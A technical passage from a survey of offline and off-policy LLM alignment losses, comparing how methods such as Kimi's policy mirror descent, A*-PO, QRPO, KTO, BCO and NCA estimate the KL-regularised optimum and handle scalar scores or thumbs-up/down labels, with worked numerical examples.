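In the running example, the mean reward is 0.7 and V* is 1.027. Using the mean in place of V* at τ = 1 gives target log-ratios of −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C. These imply probabilities of 0.248, 0.405 and 0.734, which sum to 1.387. No policy can meet all three targets, so least squares can only fit them approximately.

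Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what the compromise is. They studied the method because, by their account, the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two large Chinese language models, trained with it. Training there proceeds in rounds. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, the developers fit the policy to their scores, and the updated policy becomes the reference for the next round. In one round, the policy that minimises the loss satisfies

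log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = (r(y) − r̄)/τ − (λ/τ²) · π(y)/π_ref(y)

where r̄ is the mean score under the reference policy and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Xu and colleagues write the solution with the Lambert W function, which solves equations of this form.) The exact solution subtracts the same amount from every response's log-ratio. Here the amount grows with the response's own gain in probability, so the responses that gain most are held back most.

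Solving this equation for the example gives the following policies:

| τ | Sum of the target probabilities | Optimal policy (A, B, C) | Policy fitted with the mean (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.003 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 |
| 1 | 1.387 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.225, 0.322, 0.453 |
| 0.1 | about 88,000 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.000, 0.282, 0.718 |

The error shrinks as τ grows because V* approaches the mean. For large τ, the gap between them is roughly the variance of the scores divided by 2τ. At τ = 1, the compromise moves B in the wrong direction, but the objective J still reaches 1.014, close to the best possible value of 1.027. At τ = 0.1, J reaches only 1.628 out of a possible 1.839.

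Xu and colleagues regard the compromise as an advantage. They prove that it exactly solves a different problem, whose objective adds a second penalty to the KL divergence. This penalty is λ/2τ times the χ² divergence, the average over the reference policy of (π/π_ref − 1)², which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. The effect is strongest when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten, and correct solutions score 1 and all others 0. At τ = 0.1, the exact solution with only the KL penalty would raise the success rate to more than 99.9% in a single round, while the policy fitted with the mean would reach about 75%.

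The more cautious step is useful when developers have only a few responses and the scores may be a poor guide to which are good. According to Xu and colleagues' analysis, the mean is also much less sensitive to sampling error than an estimate of V* from the same responses. They report better results on mathematical reasoning tasks than with GRPO, a widely used on-policy method that also compares each response with others to the same prompt.

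A cautious update sacrifices less when training has many rounds, because the next round can continue from where the last one stopped. Matrenok and colleagues show that N exact rounds at regularisation strength τ, with the reference updated after each, lead to the same policy as one round at τ/N. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the average score after t exact rounds is at most τ log(1/p₀)/t below the maximum, where p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives a best response. In the example p₀ is 0.2, so at τ = 1 the shortfall is at most 0.16 after ten rounds. These results are of limited use offline, because someone with a fixed log can't collect new responses between rounds. The logged responses may also come from a different policy, in which case their mean score isn't the reference policy's mean.

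If a log contains several responses per prompt, subtracting τ times the mean log-ratio from the mean score avoids the error, as in the formula for V^π in the derivation of DRO-P. For the optimal policy in the example, the mean log-ratio under the reference is −0.327, so the formula gives 0.7 + 0.327, which is exactly V*. The per-prompt variance loss includes this term automatically, but it requires processing all the responses to a prompt together. It is less clear whether this works better in practice, since Xu and colleagues' argument implies that the error usefully restrains training.

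### Sampling from the reference policy

V* depends only on how the reference policy's responses score, so a developer who can score new text can estimate it before training. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this as the first stage of a method named A*-PO. The reference policy writes N responses to each prompt, and the estimate replaces the average in the definition of V* by an average over this sample:

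V̂(x) = τ log [ (1/N) Σ_i exp(r_i/τ) ]

This stage needs no gradients and runs in parallel on ordinary text-generation software. The estimate tends to be too low because the expected logarithm of a noisy average is lower than the logarithm of the true average.

The number of samples needed depends on how rare the highest scores are. Brantley and colleagues work mainly on mathematics, where a solution scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so the estimate depends only on the fraction of sampled solutions that are correct. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in ten, a hundred samples typically give the target log-ratio to within about 0.3, however small τ is. Their theoretical guarantee also limits the effect of a small τ, because the part of the error that comes from estimating V* grows with exp(1/τ) − 1 or with one divided by the lowest success rate on any prompt, whichever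 is smaller. They use eight samples, which are much less reliable. On the same problem, all eight are wrong 43% of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

Scores with a long upper tail are a different matter. Matrenok and colleagues calculate the error for scores that follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. For a large enough sample, the standard deviation of the estimate is

(τ/√N) · √( exp(σ²/τ²) − 1 )

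With σ = 1 and τ = 1, a hundred samples bring this down to 0.13. With τ = 0.1 the exponential is e^100, and they conclude that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples per prompt, although e^100 is closer to 10^43. The average of exp(r/τ) then depends almost entirely on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, and finding even one would take around 10^23 draws. A real reward model's scores are unlikely to follow a Gaussian that far out, so the figure is best read as an illustration, but any long upper tail causes the same kind of difficulty.

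A*-PO can tolerate a poor estimate because its second stage is on-policy. At each step, the current policy samples one new response per prompt, and the update uses the same squared loss as DRO, with V̂ in place of the value network. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero because their probabilities sum to one. Changing V therefore affects how noisy individual updates are, but not their average. For logged responses from another policy, the average of ∇log π isn't zero, so an error in V biases the update.

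The A*-PO experiments used τ = 0.5 to get a smoother estimate of V*, then τ = 0.001 for training. For a problem that the reference policy solves half the time, V* is 0.717 at τ = 0.5 and 0.999 at τ = 0.001. In offline training, this mismatch would shift every target log-ratio for that problem by about 282, so these settings are unsuitable for a fixed log.

These estimates worked well in on-policy training. Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The largest model solved 76.2% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test when trained with their method, compared with 74.4% with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method with a value network, and 73.2% with GRPO. Differences of this size on 500 problems could be chance, and the three methods performed about equally on the smaller models. The time saving is more convincing,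 since training the largest model took 11 hours, including the sampling stage, compared with about 20 hours with either PPO or GRPO.

The researchers also varied N from 1 to 32 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The reward during training rose almost steadily with N, but accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about N = 8. They then varied the τ used for the estimate. Results improved as τ fell from infinity, where the estimate is the mean score, towards 1/8, and the researchers suggest that a lower τ makes the threshold too high. The log-mean-exp estimate therefore beat the plain mean in this test, whereas Xu and colleagues' analysis favours the mean. The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues compare the estimates at the same small τ, where V* is hardest to estimate, and A*-PO avoids that problem by using a larger τ for the estimate than for the training.

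Later work uses the same estimate in off-policy training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) proposes OAPL, in which an older copy of the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. The older copy is also the reference policy, so the same responses serve as both the training data and the sample for estimating V*. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) describes this as a common pattern in recent methods, which fit the log-ratio relative to the old policy without importance weights.

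This arrangement could suit some fixed logs. If one known model wrote several scored responses to every prompt, a developer could use that model as the reference and estimate V* without generating or scoring new responses. However, the developer would need the model's probabilities for its responses. The penalty would also keep the trained policy close to that model, which may be worse than the one the developer wanted to start from. Finally, errors in V* would do more than add noise, so the estimate would have to be more accurate than A*-PO requires.

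### Ranks in place of scores

QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, avoids estimating V* by changing the score. It replaces the score of a response by its rank among the reference policy's own responses to the prompt:

q(x,y) = the probability that a response from π_ref scores no higher than y

A rank of 0.9 means that the response does at least as well as 90% of what the reference policy writes.

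Suppose that the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur. Then 30% of the reference policy's responses have ranks of at most 0.3, by the definition of a rank, and the same holds for every other fraction. In other words, the ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, the model or the original scores. The partition function is the average of exp(q/τ) over the reference policy, and for a uniform distribution this is an easy integral:

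Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/τ) dt = τ ( exp(1/τ) − 1 )

So V* = τ log Z is a known constant, the same for every prompt. It is 0.77 at τ = 0.1 and 0.95 at τ = 0.01. When the training responses come from the reference policy itself, only the best 23% should gain probability at τ = 0.1, and only the best 5% at τ = 0.01. (The published loss leaves out the −1 in the formula, which makes V* equal to 1 + τ log τ. This is harmless for τ up to 0.1, but at τ = 1 it gives 1 instead of 0.54.)

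Before training, the reference policy generates n responses to every prompt in the dataset, and a reward model or automatic check scores them. The estimated rank of a logged response is the fraction of these n that score no higher than it does. Training minimises (rank − V* − τ × log-ratio)². It needs no value network or further text generation. Unlike DRO, this method gives each record a definite target even if its prompt has only one logged response.

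With five reference samples and τ = 0.1, the targets are:

| Reference samples scoring no higher | Rank | Target log-ratio | Factor applied to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +2.30 | 10 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +0.30 | 1.35 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | −1.70 | 0.18 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −3.70 | 0.025 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −5.70 | 0.003 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −7.70 | 0.0005 |

These steps are so coarse that the luck of a single sample can decide whether a response becomes more likely or loses four fifths of its probability. With only one reference sample, the target is either +2.3 or −7.7.

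But the errors average out. A response of median quality should have a target of −2.7. With one reference sample it gets +2.3 half the time and −7.7 half the time, which average to −2.7. Least squares fits averages, so a network that generalises across many similar prompts can still learn the right target. The errors in estimating V* from a sample don't average out, because that estimate is too low on average. The size of the error in the target is also manageable. For a response with true rank q, the rank estimated from n samples has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n), so when q is 0.8 the target log-ratio is typically off by 1.8 with five samples and by 0.9 with twenty.

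### How many reference samples QRPO needs

Matrenok and colleagues measured how performance changes with n, the number of reference samples, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Magpie-Air dataset, using scores from the ArmoRM reward model. When the reference policy had generated the training responses, performance rose steadily as n increased. When the responses came from the dataset, which a stronger model had generated, one or three reference samples were enough to get close to the best result, and more samples added very little.

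The formula for the error explains the difference. Most responses from a stronger model rank near the top, where q(1−q) is small, so one sample usually gives the same answer as twenty. For the same reason, the ranks barely distinguish between these responses. A response that beats 95% of the reference policy's output and one that beats 99.9% will usually both have an estimated rank of 1.

The better source of training responses depended on τ. At τ = 0.1, training on the reference policy's own responses gave better results, even with relatively few reference samples. At τ = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall, and the reference policy's own responses needed many reference samples to come close. These results come from one model, one dataset and one reward model, so the number of reference samples needed may differ on other tasks.

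The main experiments used only one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. Using so few samples limits the computation needed for preparation, but it weakens one of the main arguments for the method. With one reference sample, the training target depends only on whether the logged response scores at least as high as one other response to the same prompt. This comparison is much like the label on a preference pair and loses the same information. The developer must also generate the second response, although no human has to judge it.

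### What ranking does to the meaning of a score

Ranking keeps the order of the scores for a prompt and discards the distances between them. It therefore doesn't matter if a reward model scores responses to one prompt between 0 and 1 and responses to another between 5 and 50, and a single extremely high score can't dominate the training. The same τ also means the same thing on every dataset. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for ranks resembles the result of drawing 1/τ + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeping the best, which at τ = 0.1 means the best of 11.

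But the distances sometimes matter. Suppose the reference policy usually passes none of a programming task's 50 tests, and a logged program passes two. The program doesn't work, but its rank is near 1, so training makes it up to ten times as likely at τ = 0.1. On an easy task where nearly every program passes all 50 tests, a program that passes 49 has a rank near 0, so training almost eliminates it. A method that used the pass rate itself would score the first program 0.04 and the second 0.98, though it would still compare each score with a threshold for its prompt.

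Ties cause a further problem because they make the ranks non-uniform. In the running example, A, B and C have ranks of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At τ = 0.1 the correct V* for these ranks is 0.859, but the formula for continuous scores gives 0.770. B's rank lies between these two values, so using the continuous formula would make B more likely when it should become less likely. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate formula that uses estimates of how often the reference policy gets each score. They don't focus on this case, and they leave open whether ranking still reduces the noise there.

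With right-or-wrong scores, ranking greatly weakens the effect of rare successes even when the formula is correct, and these are often the most valuable records in a log. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, a correct solution has rank 1 and a wrong one has rank 1 − p, so they differ by only p. For a hard problem with p = 0.05, the optimal policy at τ = 0.1 succeeds just 8% of the time with ranks, compared with more than 99% with the original scores of 0 and 1.

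A developer can apply another function f to the ranks to change their distribution, and Z remains a known number as long as the integral of exp(f(t)/τ) is finite. For example, the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function turns uniform ranks into Gaussian scores, with Z = exp(1/(2τ²)). It also gives an infinite score to any response that beats every reference sample, so the estimated ranks would need adjusting first. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that taking the logarithm of the ranks did slightly worse than using them unchanged. Such functions impose the same distribution on every prompt and can't recover the distances between the original scores.

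Ranks also become less informative as the model improves, because they still compare responses with those of the starting model. Once nearly everything the policy writes would beat the reference samples, new responses all rank close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training, which requires generating and scoring new reference responses each time.

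## Losses for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

When users can only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the score has just two values, 1 and 0, and V* becomes much simpler. Let q be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that earn a thumbs-up. The partition function is then

Z = 1 − q + q exp(1/τ)

so V* = τ log Z depends on the prompt only through q. A developer still has to estimate q for every prompt.

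### What the regularised objective implies

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a thumbs-up response by exp(1/τ). If 60% of the reference policy's responses are thumbs-up, the odds are 1.5 to 1. They rise to about 4.1 to 1 (80% thumbs-up) at τ = 1 and about 11 to 1 (92%) at τ = 0.5.

In the running example, suppose users like B and C but dislike A, so q = 0.5. At τ = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.269 for A, 0.439 for B and 0.292 for C. B gains a lot, whereas it lost slightly with scores of 0, 1 and 2. B and C keep their original ratio of 3 to 2 because the labels don't show which is better.

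Real users disagree, so the same response can appear in a log with both labels. Suppose that 20% of users like A, 60% like B and 90% like C. For a response with approval rate p, write c for the value that the model fits to its score, V + τ log-ratio. The average squared error is then

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best c is p. DRO therefore treats every record of B as if it had a score of 0.6. The loss can no longer reach zero, but the optimal policy is the same as for a log of approval rates.

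The improvement is smaller when the same response gets mixed votes. At τ = 1, the approval rate in this example rises from 46% to only 54%. If each response always received the same label, the odds rule would raise the rate from 46% to 70%. A developer has to lower τ to get a large improvement from mixed votes. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives C 93% of the time and the approval rate is 88%.

### KTO's value function

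KTO is based on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In 1992, Kahneman and Tversky fitted a formula to people's choices between monetary gambles. With the median fitted parameters, the perceived value of a $100 gain is 57.5 and that of a $100 loss is −129.5.

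Ethayarajh and colleagues adapt this formula to text. The outcome is now the log-ratio of a response, ℓ, and z₀ is the reference point. They replace the power function in the original with the logistic function σ, which has a similar S-shape but is more stable to optimise. The loss on one record is

thumbs-up: λ_D [ 1 − σ( β(ℓ − z₀) ) ]

thumbs-down: λ_U [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − ℓ) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, replace the fixed loss aversion in the original value function. β, usually set to 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off on either side of z₀.

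The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, it forces the model to learn what specifically makes a response good, because if training raises the response's probability in a crude way that also changes much else, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

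This explanation is only partly right, because the training procedure treats z₀ as a constant when it computes gradients. A rise in z₀ therefore only changes which records have the most influence, and never pulls the policy back towards the reference.

In the example, where A is disliked and B and C are liked, every KTO update from a record of A pushes A's probability down, and no term pushes it up. The updates can't balance while all three responses have positive probability, so A's probability falls towards zero, although the regularised objective at τ = 1 would leave it at 0.269. The downward push weakens slowly. At β = 0.1, it is still 87% as strong as at the start when A's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value. How far a KTO policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

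### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch and pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, with the last prompt taking the first response. For m records, the estimate is

ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) Σ log [ π(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ] )

All records in the batch share this value. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because matched responses are in the dataset as examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

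If one prompt asks about Ethernet cables and the next asks for a poem, the estimate measures how training has changed the probability of answering the cable question with the poem. The policy would almost never give that answer, so a true KL divergence gives it almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It can be too low if the model learns to avoid bad responses whatever the prompt, and replacing negative values with zero pushes it up. They add that people's own reference points are also biased towards whatever they judged recently, but this analogy doesn't show that the two biases match.

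If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the same good responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so they can set z₀ to zero and skip the extra pass through the models.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad examples

A log may contain far more of one label than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D × (number of good examples) is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U × (number of bad examples). With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15.

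The weights determine which responses gain probability when votes are mixed. For a response with approval rate p, the average KTO loss pushes its probability up if

λ_D p > λ_U (1 − p)

With equal weights, a response needs approval from more than half its users. In a log with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, few responses would pass. Setting λ_D = 10 lowers the threshold to 9.1%, which is also the average approval rate in that log. Balancing the two classes therefore in effect compares each response's approval rate with the dataset average, without accounting for some prompts being harder than others.

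In a test of this scheme, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples from a dataset and set λ_D to 13.33. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

The best ratio seems to vary between datasets. The researchers found that 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three preference datasets and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of good and bad examples, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 45.4%, even though both values are within the recommended range. The researchers also suggest giving bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in reducing toxic output.

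### What happened without each part

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and measured the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks: GSM8K, BBH, MMLU (knowledge) and HumanEval (programming).

| Loss | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
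| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO with a concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 28.8 |

Setting z₀ to zero lowered scores by 4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH and made almost no difference elsewhere. This is weak evidence that z₀ matters. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems, and a 4-point difference on a sample that small could easily be chance. The table also gives results from only one training run per variant.

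The shape of the value function made a much larger difference. The concave version uses log σ instead of σ, which turns the loss into cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a two-class classifier. The model trained with this version lost most of the gain on GSM8K and did worse than the starting model on BBH.

Using a linear value function nearly destroyed performance on BBH. The push on a bad response never weakens, so its log-probability can keep falling without limit, which may also damage the model's handling of other text. The model's MMLU score stayed close to that of the starting model, so it hadn't lost its knowledge. BBH counted only exact matches, so the model may have scored badly because it stopped giving answers in the required form.

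### How each loss treats surprising labels

These differences come from how strongly each record affects the policy. For a thumbs-up record, KTO, cross-entropy and DRO's squared loss all multiply ∇log π by a weight, which the next table gives without constant factors. The first column is the scaled gap, which is β(ℓ − z₀) for KTO and cross-entropy, and τℓ for the squared loss with V fixed at 0.5.

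| Scaled gap | KTO | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0066 | 0.993 | 5.5 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | −4.5 |

KTO's weight is greatest at the reference point and almost disappears far from it in either direction. If a response that a user liked has a gap of −5, the policy has made that response much less likely, and KTO gives it little weight. This is right if the user clicked the wrong button, but it can cause underfitting if the response is good and hard for the model to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

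Cross-entropy gives such a record nearly its full weight, and the squared loss gives it more weight the further it is from its target. A single wrong click can therefore have a large effect on DRO, although opposite errors cancel out if there are enough votes. The squared loss is also the only one of the three whose weight changes sign, so DRO makes a liked response less likely again once it has become more likely than its target.

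KTO's protection against wrong labels develops only during training. At the start, every log-ratio and z₀ are zero, so correct and incorrect labels have the same weight. KTO discounts a label only after training on other records has moved the answer's log-ratio far from z₀ in the direction opposite to the label. At β = 0.1, a scaled gap of 5 requires a log-ratio about 50 away from z₀. That is a very large change for a short answer, but for an answer of 200 tokens it averages 0.25 per token.

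The losses also handle mixed votes differently. For the approval rates of 20%, 60% and 90%, the targets for the scaled log-ratio, measured from each method's threshold for cross-entropy and KTO, are:

| Response | Squared loss, V = V* = 0.5 | Cross-entropy | KTO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20% like it) | −0.30 | −1.39 | as low as possible |
| B (60%) | 0.10 | 0.41 | as high as possible |
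| C (90%) | 0.40 | 2.20 | as high as possible |

Minimizing the squared loss fits a response's approval rate, p, and minimizing cross-entropy fits the log-odds of p, log[p/(1 − p)]. KTO's average loss for the response is linear in σ, so it is lowest at one end of σ's range, and the majority label determines which end. KTO always pushes the probabilities of both B and C up, although they still can't both reach 1.

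KTO follows the majority, which makes it robust when the minority votes are errors. This is less attractive when users really disagree, because the loss still favors making a response more likely when 40% of users dislike it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this way of settling disagreements conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### The dispute over the normalising term

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch, which they say biases it towards suboptimal policies. KTO's definition allows a different z₀ for every prompt, but training uses a shared estimate.

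The harm from sharing a baseline across prompts depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose the reference policy gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 20% of the time on a hard one. At τ = 1, V* is 0.935 for the easy prompt and 0.295 for the hard one. Compared with the reference policy, the optimal policy makes a liked response only 1.07 times as likely on the easy prompt but about twice as likely on the hard one. At the start of training, KTO gives liked responses to both prompts the same weight.

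Even a perfect z₀ would not correct this, because z₀ estimates the KL divergence, not V*. Averaging r − V* = τℓ over the optimal policy's responses shows that τ times the KL divergence equals that policy's average score minus V*. When A is disliked and B and C are liked, the average score is 0.731, V* is 0.620 and the KL divergence is 0.111. At the start of training, z₀ is zero for every prompt, regardless of difficulty.

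The KTO paper appeared before DRO, but it contains an implicit reply. KTO is meant to serve a different goal, maximising the value that people perceive in the model's responses, and the KL-regularised objective doesn't determine this value. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that it changes the perceived values if the reference point stays fixed.

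Much of the argument depends on that condition. If people come to expect better answers to a prompt whose answers are all better, their reference point moves with the scores and the difference disappears. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text by a value function for monetary gambles. So the argument shows that KTO need not be a poor approximation to DRO, but it doesn't show that KTO maximises anything users care about.

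The DRO experiments don't show that the shared term is the problem either. When DRO-V used one value per batch, it still beat the starting model more often than KTO did at its best setting, so most of the difference between the methods on that dataset probably has another cause.

### Training the policy as a classifier

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, BCO, on cross-entropy, although that loss did badly in the KTO ablation. BCO trains the policy as a classifier that predicts the user's label, with β times the log-ratio as its output.

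They justify it by a connection to DPO. Write r_w and r_l for the scaled log-ratios of a good and a bad response to the same prompt. The DPO loss on the pair is always smaller than the sum of the two separate cross-entropy losses:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

This follows because (1 + exp(−r_w))(1 + exp(r_l)) expands to 1 + exp(r_l − r_w) plus two positive terms. Lowering the right side therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss without directly comparing the two responses.

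This upper bound can be very loose. If r_w is 3 and r_l is 1, the DPO loss is 0.127 but the cross-entropy losses add up to 1.362, mostly because the bad response still has a positive log-ratio. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a threshold δ from both log-ratios. The best δ is their midpoint, here 2, which lowers the sum to 0.627. In training, they use the midpoint between the average log-ratio for all thumbs-up records and the average for all thumbs-down records, smoothed over time. Even with the best δ, the sum in this example is about five times the DPO loss, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing that it gives policies similar to DPO's.

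*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes the choice of reference point as the main difference between KTO and BCO. Their losses also differ in shape, as the table of weights shows, and BCO lacks KTO's protection against confidently wrong labels.

A single δ for the dataset doesn't account for differences between prompts, so BCO adds a second correction. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly, so most thumbs-ups are for writing and most thumbs-downs are for coding. A policy could then fit the labels partly from the topic. To prevent this, BCO uses a small classifier to estimate from the prompt alone how likely a thumbs-up is. It then multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down record by that probability divided by the probability of a thumbs-down.

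Suppose a log has 100 coding records, 20 of them thumbs-up, and 100 writing records, 80 of them thumbs-up. BCO gives a thumbs-down a weight of 0.25 on a coding prompt and 4 on a writing prompt, so the weighted labels balance within each topic, at 20 against 20 for coding and 80 against 80 for writing. KTO with equal weights would lower the probability of a coding answer that 30% of users like, but BCO treats that answer as better than average for its topic. The weighting therefore serves much the same purpose as DRO's value network, with a far smaller model.

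However, the weighting makes the model learn least from the prompts on which it does worst, because the coding records then count for 40 in total and the writing records for 160. It can also give an enormous weight to a rare thumbs-down on a prompt that almost always gets a thumbs-up.

Jung and colleagues tested the threshold δ on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. They split every pair in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, into two separate records. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO, and adding δ improved it for both models on both datasets. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved on the starting model only about half as much as DPO did, while cross-entropy with δ did better than DPO for StableLM.

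This is hard to reconcile with the KTO ablation, in which cross-entropy performed far worse. The ablation kept KTO's reference point and measured correct answers on benchmarks, whereas Jung and colleagues changed the threshold and measured GPT-4's preferences. Either difference could explain the conflict. To test the weighting, they simulated thumbs-up data by labeling UltraFeedback responses with a helpfulness score of 5 as liked and all others as disliked. They report that BCO did best on three such datasets, but real clicks are likely to be noisier than labels based on a score cut-off.

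### A classifier that recovers the exact solution

Under BCO, a response that everyone likes has no finite target, so the loss doesn't specify how far the policy should move. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) sets up a different classification problem with a finite target. Its method, NCA, trains the policy to classify whether a response came from the optimal policy or the reference policy.

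Since the optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/τ)/Z, the correct answer depends only on that factor. For each response from the reference policy, the loss is

−[ exp(r/τ)/Z ] log σ(s) − log σ(−s)

where s is the log-ratio multiplied by a constant, which is 1 here. The first term pushes the response's probability up and the second pushes it down. They balance when s = r/τ − log Z, which is exactly the log-ratio of the optimal policy. In the example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the upward weights for A, B and C are 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645. Their logarithms are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, the log-ratios from the original calculation.

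NCA also handles thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels correctly. When A is disliked and B and C are liked, A's upward weight is 0.538 and its downward weight is 1, so A settles at 0.269 instead of falling towards zero.

However, NCA needs Z, which Chen and colleagues estimate from several scored responses to the same prompt. With only one response, this estimate makes the upward and downward weights equal regardless of the score, so the loss is lowest when the policy doesn't change. For 0/1 labels, Z depends only on q, so a prompt classifier like BCO's could in principle supply it, but Chen and colleagues used numerical scores and four responses per prompt.

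In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, and KTO scored 7.12. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, KTO scored 91.9% and NCA 90.3%. NCA scored higher on only one of the two benchmarks, even though it used the full scores, which carry more information than the preference-derived labels KTO used.

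### Other thresholds

Later methods mostly keep the S-shaped or cross-entropy loss and change the threshold. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapt KTO to diffusion models, which write text by refining a whole passage in parallel. Estimating even one log-ratio for such a model takes a lot of compute, so they drop the mismatched pairs and set the threshold to the average estimated log-ratio of the batch's own records. They prove that, among thresholds shared by a whole batch, this average minimises the noise that these estimates add.

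When the labels are unbalanced, using the batch average can make the rarer label count for even less. Suppose nine liked responses have a scaled log-ratio of 2 and one disliked response has −2. The average is 1.6, so the gap is 0.4 for the liked responses and −3.6 for the disliked one. KTO's weight is then 0.24 for each liked response and only 0.026 for the disliked one. BCO's midpoint would be zero, so all ten responses would have the same weight.

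*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) learns the threshold during training. A small linear function computes it from the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the loss is cross-entropy on either side of it. This comes closest to DRO's value network and has the same weakness. With one response per prompt, a flexible enough threshold could fit every label without any change to the policy. A linear function is less able to do this than a full network, but the experiments don't test the problem because their training data had one preferred and three rejected responses for every prompt.

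A threshold can also supply missing labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a few preference pairs to find the threshold on the model's average log-probability per token that best separates good responses from bad. It then labels unrated responses as good or bad according to which side they fall on. The paper reports that Mistral 7B trained this way with 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs beat strong baselines that used 10%. Because the labels depend on the model's own probabilities, a fluent but wrong answer can be labeled good, and training can then make it even more likely.

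### Logs with only one kind of label

If a log contains only thumbs-ups, every score is 1, and DRO can reach zero loss by setting V to 1 and leaving the policy unchanged. This is correct under the regularised objective, because a constant score gives no reason to prefer one response to another. KTO instead makes every logged response more likely, because the label alone determines whether it raises or lowers a response's probability.

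Training with KTO on good examples only is similar to ordinary fine-tuning on them. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it, the model averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The advantage came entirely from GSM8K and disappeared at β = 0.01.

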